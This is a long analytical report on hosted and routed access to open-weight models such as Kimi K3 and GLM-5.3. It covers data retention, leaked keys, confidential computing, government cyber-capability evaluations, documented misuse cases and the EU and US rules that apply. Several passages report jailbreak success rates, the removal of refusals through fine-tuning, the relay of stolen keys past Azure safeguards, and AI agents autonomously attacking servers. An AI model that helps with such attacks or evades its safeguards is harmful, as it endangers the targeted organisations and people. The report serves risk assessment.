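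App users depend on their app maker's choice. For example, *AI Privacy*, from the maker of the code editor Zed, promises that the company's agreements with model providers require zero data retention, except for models whose provider insists on keeping data for safety. A user who switches models in a menu may therefore also change which retention rules apply.

Free models need particular care. OpenRouter has separate settings for whether free and paid models may train on a customer's prompts, so someone who has excluded training only for paid models could still send text to a free one that trains on it. In late August, a free model called Ox Alpha processed 17.5 trillion tokens in a week and topped OpenRouter's ranking, according to 一色. Its developer was anonymous, so users couldn't judge the reputation of the company receiving their text.

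### Leaked keys and faulty gateways

An API key works like a password to a paid account. Programmers sometimes leave one in code they publish, or in an app that anyone can download and take apart. Whoever finds it can use the models at the owner's expense, and any harmful requests appear to come from the owner.

OpenRouter holds customers responsible for all charges under their keys, authorised or not, unless its own breach of the terms directly caused them. Prepaid credit limits the loss to the balance, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups. A single purchase of credit can be as large as $25,000. It is safer to keep keys on a server, give each one a low spending limit and replace any that might have leaked.

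Some companies avoid outside routers by running their own gateway, using software such as LiteLLM, an open-source program that offers many models through one API. This sends their prompts through one fewer company, but the companies running the gateways take on the router's security risks. The gateway holds the API keys for every host and may log every employee's prompts. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the program, or slips malicious code into an update, could steal all the keys and logged prompts at once.

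A company can reduce the damage by keeping the gateway off the public internet, turning off prompt logs and checking new versions before installing them. A small firm without anyone to do this work may be safer with a commercial router.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides a prompt from the company that owns the machine. It uses the protected hardware described earlier, which can prove which program a host runs. It works roughly as follows.

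1. A program in the protected area creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one there.
2. The processor signs a statement that identifies the program and its public key.
3. The user's software checks the statement and encrypts the prompt with the public key.
4. The program decrypts the prompt inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

A router in between can forward the message but can't read it. DuckDuckGo offers gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B this way through a host called Tinfoil, and says Tinfoil can't see the prompts or the answers. This is better than a promise of zero retention because it relies on a technical barrier rather than the host's good behaviour.

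The user still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the program. The processor will sign a statement identifying the approved program even if that program sends a copy of each prompt elsewhere. Researchers have also broken several protected hardware designs, often using physical access to the machine, which a dishonest host has. The user's app can still read everything, and the host still sees when requests arrive and roughly how long they are.

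Both of Tinfoil's models are far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Kimi K3 would need protection across at least eight accelerators and the connections between them.

Routers and hosts can't filter text in the usual way if it is hidden from them. A host could instead put a filter inside the protected program and let it send out only a warning, much like OpenAI's alerts. Users would have to trust that the filter sends nothing else, but they could check this if the host published the code.

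## How does hosted access change the risk of misuse?

Someone who wants to do harm with a hosted model usually has other means as well. Marginal risk is the extra harm to expect from a person who has a particular route to a model, compared with the same person without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) because much of the earlier research on open-weight models had not compared them with search engines and existing tools.

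Suppose 1,000 people try to break into small companies. Twenty succeed with the tools they already have, and 25 succeed with a large open-weight model, so the model's marginal risk is five break-ins. If there were no hosted service and three of the five additional people would have rented a server and run the model themselves, hosting accounts for only two of those break-ins.

Hosting can also lower the risk. Someone who would otherwise run a copy of a model with its refusals removed may use a host instead because that is easier. The host may filter requests and will probably have a record of the payment.

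### A novice, a criminal group and a state

Hosted access most helps people who have a payment card but little technical skill. Without a host, they could still use a closed model, which is more capable but has stronger safeguards, or a much weaker model on a laptop. To run Kimi K3 themselves, they would have to rent a server with eight B300s, download the weights and fix any problems. A patient hobbyist could manage that, but signing up with a host takes minutes. Using a host also leaves traces that running a model on a laptop doesn't, such as a card payment, an IP address and perhaps stored prompts.

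A criminal group that already rents accelerators gains little ability from a host, because it can run the same weights itself. A weekend on the B300 server costs about $2,600, which is small next to many ransom payments. A host would be cheaper for occasional use and would save the group some work. But careful criminals have a reason to avoid hosts, because a host can read every prompt, while a company that rents out GPUs normally sees only the account, the payment and how heavily the machine is being used.

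Hosting makes almost no difference to what a state with its own data centres can do, and using a foreign host would give that host traces of the state's activity that it could easily have kept private. Some state hackers use hosted models anyway, probably for convenience.

### How well open-weight models hack

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two large open-weight models with older closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience in security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

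AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. AISI's main estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap fits GLM-5.2 but is too small for V4-Pro on long attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

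The simulation is in some ways easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the model starts with access to the network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. It reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on the same network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

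The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

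*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports similar results. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had done by the end of 2025. But it completed none of the hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

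GLM-5.3, released in August, completed three of 13 cyberattack scenarios at least once in controlled tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a slightly different test. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's estimate, also based on GLM-5.3, is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

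In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 performed almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had announced in April and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete ExploitBench attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

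In these comparisons, CAISI turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with the filters on. Someone planning a crime can use a closed model only for what it will do with those filters in place, so an open-weight model several months behind may be the most capable one that will help them. The marginal risk can therefore be larger than the gap in ability alone would imply.

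Moonshot tried to reduce this risk in K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related data from its training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this filtering (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these results.

### What the models refuse, and who was running them

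GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how someone words a request. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Security staff build attacks to test their own systems, so a model trained to be useful to them will also help a criminal who leaves out the motive.

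In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

Results like these apply to the version the testers ran. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that a host's API may give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. Anzen Research, an independent model auditor, found that some of its refusal figures for Kimi K3 partly reflected the provider's filters.

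| Tester and model | Version tested | Response to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro | Run by CAISI on cloud GPUs | Not tested |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights at 8 bits, on CAISI's cloud servers | Refused most openly malicious questions but no exploit tasks |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not the developers' own services; otherwise unstated | V4-Pro refused occasionally, and a few repeat attempts were enough |
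| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Unstated; the weights were not yet public | Safeguards did not stop attacks |
| Irregular, Kimi K3 | Self-hosted | Not reported |

Irregular says GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's and Irregular's results are consistent with theirs.

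None of these tests measures how much a hosted model helps a novice, because experts designed the tasks and set up the software around the models. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned published browser flaws into a working attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. Building the attack took eight hours of model time and only 20 minutes of a person's attention, but that person knew what to ask for and how to check the result.

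Such prices are unlikely to deter anyone. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro fails partly by chance, not if a step is beyond its ability.

### Hacking cases

The best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic ran the model in both cases, so it could reconstruct much of what the attackers had done.

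In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that got its commands from a hosted open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's API. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

Many of the infected computers couldn't run a model of that size. Russia could run one itself, but using Hugging Face's service saved the attackers from setting up a server. It also meant Hugging Face could stop the malware from using the model by cancelling its keys.

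In other cases, it is not known how the attacker got access to the model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent. The hacker sent instructions by Telegram, and the agent chose targets and attacked them without further help. In one session it found 84 servers running a certain program and judged that only one might be vulnerable, but its attack on that server failed.

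A Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to run an agent that attacked servers on its own, but none of the agent's independent attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and took data from three, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the hacker describes themselves as a security researcher, so they weren't a novice. They probably paid for access, since DeepSeek's large models need data-centre hardware, but neither article says whether they got it from DeepSeek, another hosting company or a service that routes requests to hosts.

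TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* names three groups that TeamT5 connects with DeepSeek, though for one of them TeamT5 says only that DeepSeek is the likely model. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the groups may also have hired more people or become easier to detect. Here too, it is unknown how the groups accessed the model.

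As of August, TeamT5 hadn't recorded an attack that used Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. Self-hosting may be too expensive for small groups, but a hosting service charges only for the tokens they use. Hackers may prefer DeepSeek simply because it is much cheaper and has weak safeguards. K3's weights had also been public for only a few weeks.

NDTV also reports that Chinese hackers have used American models. A small company that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and a group called Slime22 used Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Stricter safeguards evidently didn't stop either of them, although TeamT5 says hackers have to put in much more effort to use Western models.

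The best-known report of misuse of a self-hosted model was a false alarm. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. Researchers at New York University then said PromptLock was their own experiment.

### Sexual images made without consent

In early 2025 Microsoft described a group that had used leaked customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service. The group got around the safeguards and resold access to a closed model through a relay. Buyers used it to make, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Around New Year 2026, users of X used Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. Grok's image model is also closed, and these users reached it through the developer's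 own app.

Police often don't say which model a suspect used. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but didn't name the model.

Large open-weight language models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 don't generate images, so they have little to do with this kind of abuse. Open-weight image generators are much smaller, and many run on a gaming computer. Hosts and "nudify" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, mainly help people who lack the hardware or patience to set up a model.

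| Case | Model | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Developer's service |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Developer's service |
| Malware linked to APT28, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight) | Host, through Hugging Face |
| Lone hacker with Hermes Agent, 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Unknown |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5, 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek (open-weight) | Unknown |
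| Sexual images of celebrities, reported 2025 | Azure OpenAI (closed) | Relay with stolen keys |
| Sexualised photographs on X, 2025–26 | Grok (closed) | Developer's app |

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using a frontier-scale open-weight model, whether through an independent host or a router, or on their own or rented machines.

### Why reported cases are a poor guide

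The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish what they find. Independent hosts rarely publish such reports, and many delete prompts after processing them. When someone runs a model on their own machines, no outside company sees the prompts.

Suppose 100 criminals use closed models, 100 use hosted open-weight models, and 100 run open-weight models themselves. If closed-model developers catch 30, hosts catch three, and one self-hosting criminal is discovered by accident, closed models account for 88% of the known cases but only a third of the misuse.

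The cases above came to light largely by accident, and more careful criminals would not have appeared in either report. Unit 42 found the lone hacker because the AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the hacker's files. Thousands of screenshots on a publicly accessible drive led researchers to the company selling hacking tools.

Investigators can also start from the victim's computers, where the attackers may have left scripts or logs. This works even if the attackers ran the model themselves, but TeamT5 admits that the traces don't always identify the model.

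Published cases can also exaggerate the harm. A developer chooses which cases to publicise, and may include accounts it closed before any harm occurred. Developers of closed models benefit if people see open-weight models as dangerous, and security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. We can't tell from the number of reports which access route causes the most harm, or whether misuse is rising as fast as the reports suggest.

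### Security teams, private data and research

Security teams use the same abilities to find flaws before criminals do. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations.

Defenders may get more out of a somewhat weaker model than attackers do, because defenders can often fix a flaw once they find it. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports tests in which GLM-5.2 found flaws roughly as well as Claude Mythos. But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed that gap, so the defenders' advantage may not last.

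Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This gave them a head start over criminals but left out other defenders. A small hospital or the volunteers who maintain an old program can use an open-weight model without applying to anyone, and through a hosting service, they can do so without paying for their own server. Moonshot makes a similar argument for publishing weights, citing older systems that get little attention.

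Weak safeguards sometimes help security professionals. A team investigating a break-in may need a model to explain malicious code or reproduce an attack, but the filters around a closed model may block these requests because they can't always distinguish the team from an attacker. Some developers give vetted professionals versions with fewer restrictions, but a team may not have time to wait for approval during an emergency.

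Hosted access is less suitable for confidential material. The records of a break-in at a hospital may contain patients' names and staff passwords, which the hospital shouldn't send to a host with only a privacy policy to protect them. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, or rent a server for a few days and delete everything afterwards. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, would need a smaller server than Kimi K3.

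Independent safety research also benefits from published weights. AISI says some of its work requires them. Researchers can use a host to see how a model answers questions, but they need the weights to examine its activations or test how easily further training removes its safeguards. They can also keep a copy of the weights, so that others can repeat the work after the developer moves on to a newer model. Anzen Research has published the logs and settings of its Kimi K3 audit, which lets other people check its figures.

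AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A gap of 4 to 7 months is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace old software. Finding more flaws does little good if nobody installs the fixes. The lone hacker's agent targeted flaws in one program that had already been fixed in newer versions, because many servers were still running older versions.

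## What does the law require of developers, hosts and routers?

The European Union has a detailed law on AI models, which places most of its duties on developers. The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies on voluntary testing, export controls and a few state laws. China mainly regulates services offered to its own public. More than one of these systems can apply to a host, for instance if it serves a Chinese model to European customers from a data centre that uses American chips.

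### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test for such models. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Every frontier-scale language model took far more than that.

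The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. Offering a free download is enough. Each provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

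Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, a developer has to license the model so that anyone can use, change and pass it on, and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Developers can keep the training data secret, apart from the summary, so the Act requires much less than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

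The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, and can argue that its model doesn't pose this risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

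These duties suit closed models better than open-weight ones. Protecting weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them. Reporting incidents is difficult for a developer that never sees what other companies' customers do with its model.

### Kimi K3, and the companies that serve it

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so K3, with 104 billion active weights, would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. The same amount of text would leave K3 just below the threshold, but developers usually train larger models on more. The Commission also counts the computing used for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, and to generate synthetic training data. K3 is therefore very probably a systemic-risk model, in which case Moonshot has the full set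 of duties whatever its licence allows.

Moonshot's licence probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can require credit for the developer, but limits based on the number of users, or separate commercial licences for particular uses, normally rule out the exemption. Moonshot requires hosts with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, which closely matches the second of these restrictions. The Act's preamble also excludes models offered for a price, and Moonshot reportedly asks hosts for up to 30% of their revenue.

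The licence matters more for smaller models. Training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the systemic-risk threshold. Its modified MIT licence requires only that very large products display the model's name. This looks like a duty to give credit, although it depends on the product's size, so K2 probably qualifies for the exemption.

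| Company | Provider of K3 under the Act? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yes | All duties, including those for systemic risk |
| Host serving K3 unchanged | No | None under the rules for models |
| Host that fine-tunes K3 | Only after very extensive training | Normally none under the rules for models |
| Router | No | None under the rules for models |
| App | No, but it provides an AI system | Tell users they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; more for high-risk uses |

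Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For K3, that is at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or more than 5 trillion tokens of further training. A host that fine-tunes K3 on a billion tokens uses about one five-thousandth of that. Reaching the limit would cost about $6 million at Spheron's November price for B300 servers, assuming that each accelerator performs a quadrillion operations a second. Few hosts would spend that much, but a company that builds its own coding model on an open-weight one, as Cursor did, should calculate whether its training exceeds the limit.

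This test depends only on how much training is done, not on how the training changes the model. Removing K3's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of the limit, so a host could sell an uncensored K3 in Europe without becoming its provider. But a company that spent $6 million on training K3 to be more cautious would become its provider.

An app maker can also become the provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. The guidelines then put the developer's duties on whoever builds the model into a product for the European market. This could apply to anyone who sells a European product based on Meta's multimodal Llama 4 models, which Meta doesn't license to companies in the EU.

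### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, just over two weeks after Moonshot launched K3. It can demand documents and get access to a model to test it. It can tell a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's supply or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply.

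These powers are weaker against Moonshot than against a developer with offices in Europe. A fine may be hard to collect from a company in Beijing, and withdrawing the model wouldn't delete copies people already have. It is also unclear whether a withdrawal order would bind a European host that already has the weights, because the Act addresses such orders to the provider.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The first signatories in August 2025 included Amazon and Mistral but no Chinese developers, and Meta refused to sign.

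### Testing and access in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked, but did not require, companies to give the government early access to new models for testing. In August the White House showed technology companies a framework for these tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan who said it would cover the leading models of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models.

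Some accounts limit this exemption to American models, while others include Chinese ones. The people who spoke to Dahlkamp and colleagues described an exemption for open-weight models and mentioned no condition about nationality, so the broader account is better supported. The White House had not published the framework at that point. The difference has little practical effect, because the framework is voluntary and was meant for American developers. The exemption mainly helps companies such as Amazon and Meta, which can publish weights without taking part. The government can still test open-weight models on its own initiative, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

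The government reportedly has a larger say over closed models. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that officials had begun to decide which companies get the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these companies themselves, through cyber security testing programmes. One source said a new White House clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, set up to find and fix software flaws, would approve who gets access.

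A White House official denied this and told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the administration's decision in June to block Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security and restore access only after weeks of negotiation with Anthropic. Also in June, OpenAI limited its new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests. Even if the arrangement is formally voluntary, a developer that has seen a competitor's model blocked will probably agree to most requests.

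A router may therefore be unable to resell a new closed model, even if the router has good relations with the developer. The government has no similar way to choose who gets an open-weight model after its release.

### A plan to name users of Chinese models

In November Reuters reported that the administration was considering making US companies disclose on their websites which Chinese AI models they use. The Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed the plan, according to the Hindustan Times version of the report. The plan is not law, and Reuters' three sources didn't make clear whether it was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

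The aim is to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning the models. Reuters gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models, and that the few Chinese ones it uses are open-source and run only through approved American service providers.

Airbnb's answer shows why a disclosure that names only the model could mislead people. A customer who reads that Airbnb uses Qwen may assume that Alibaba receives their messages, but an American host runs the model and Alibaba doesn't receive them. A notice that also named the host would be more useful. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and welcomes the plan, says risks remain even when American companies run the models. That is a fair concern about hidden flaws in a model, but not about where the data goes.

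Such a rule would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2 began as a version of Kimi and then went through further training in America. A company that lets a router choose the model may use a Chinese one for some requests without knowing it. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, so this would happen often.

Moolenaar and another committee chairman, Andrew Garbarino, have already sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Reuters reported in September that a US government website also used a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

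Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions could affect American hosts far more than a disclosure rule would, particularly hosts that pay Moonshot a share of their revenue. So far, officials have not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models, according to Reuters.

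### The rule on remote access to chips

Companies in China can't legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but for several years they could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued a rule against this in November 2026.

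The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the remote-access rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

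The rule requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre that it knows gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

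The duty also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its approval. This applies even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase.

According to National Law Review's interpretation, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently still rent the same chips in Texas. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

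### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips that Chinese and other covered companies can access.

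National Law Review calculated how many accelerators it takes to exceed the limit.

| Accelerator | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A server with eight B300s, the smallest Nvidia set-up that runs Kimi K3 well, has a TPP of 432,000. A data centre could therefore rent up to 27 of these servers to Chinese companies without a licence. The 27 servers would produce about 4 billion tokens a day at the speed OpenZeka measured with 64 users on each server. They would cost about $1 million a month at Spheron's price.

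That is enough to run a fairly large chatbot service, but not to train a leading model. At a quadrillion operations a second each, the 216 accelerators would take about a year and a half to perform 10²⁵ operations. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer import every year without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

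BIS counts chips at different sites together if the sites are "linked data centres", which include those that share work over a network. Most cloud companies move work between sites this way, so they may have to add up what their Chinese customers use everywhere outside the United States.

Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule ended its export control on model weights. That control never covered published weights, so people anywhere could download K3 before the new rule and still can.

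### Customer checks and the 90-day period

Chip suppliers are now expected to find out how a data centre checks its own customers, and whether people or companies in China or another covered country own or control any of those customers, even indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

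A January BIS rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) already required the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends this kind of check to data centres around the world.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to contractually prohibit resale to covered companies, reserve a right to audit customers, and keep a running total of the computing power each group of companies uses. It also lists opaque resellers as a risk, and many of the relays that sell access to models could fit that description.

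Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027. Those that miss the date may later face export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant", but in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect the word to mean more than 12 million TPP.

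An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media. It doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or software, so a company that hosts language models can't use it.

BIS has also reinterpreted an older export control. It now says that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 for chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review treats the new interpretation as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable. Data centre operators that believed they were acting legally in 2025 therefore have to decide whether to report themselves, even though they may not have broken the law.

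BIS may not have the power to do all this. It earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the seller doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The rule remains in force unless a court or BIS changes it.

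### Does selling answers by the token count?

The rule was written with rented hardware in mind. A host that sells K3's answers by the token doesn't give customers control of the accelerators that produce them. Lawyers' published summaries contain arguments for and against treating the sale of answers this way as access to computing power, but no direct answer.

The past practice of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggests that letting foreigners use a hosted model doesn't count as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export. In other opinions, BIS took the same view of software that foreigners use on an American server but can't download, which is very similar to a hosted model. Wiley says the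 new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but doesn't completely overturn it.

A passage in the preamble, BIS's published explanation of the rule, supports the other side. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes it as covering a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo.) A host that rents accelerators in Singapore and sells K3 to a company in Shanghai seems to fit this description. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) similarly says that using remote access to train or supply models for covered companies requires a licence. Another article in the National Law Review (2026) says the control also covers access through an intermediary.

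"Providing models" could also have a narrower meaning, such as training a model for a Chinese company and handing it over. The earlier rules distinguished more clearly between training and inference. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile contains conditions for a data-centre programme that BIS has now ended. These conditions appear to have allowed API access to models and renting capacity for inference, while restricting the training of advanced models. None of these law firms mentions a similar permission in the new rule. BIS may have meant the new rule to cover inference, or it may have removed the permission along with the rest of the old programme.

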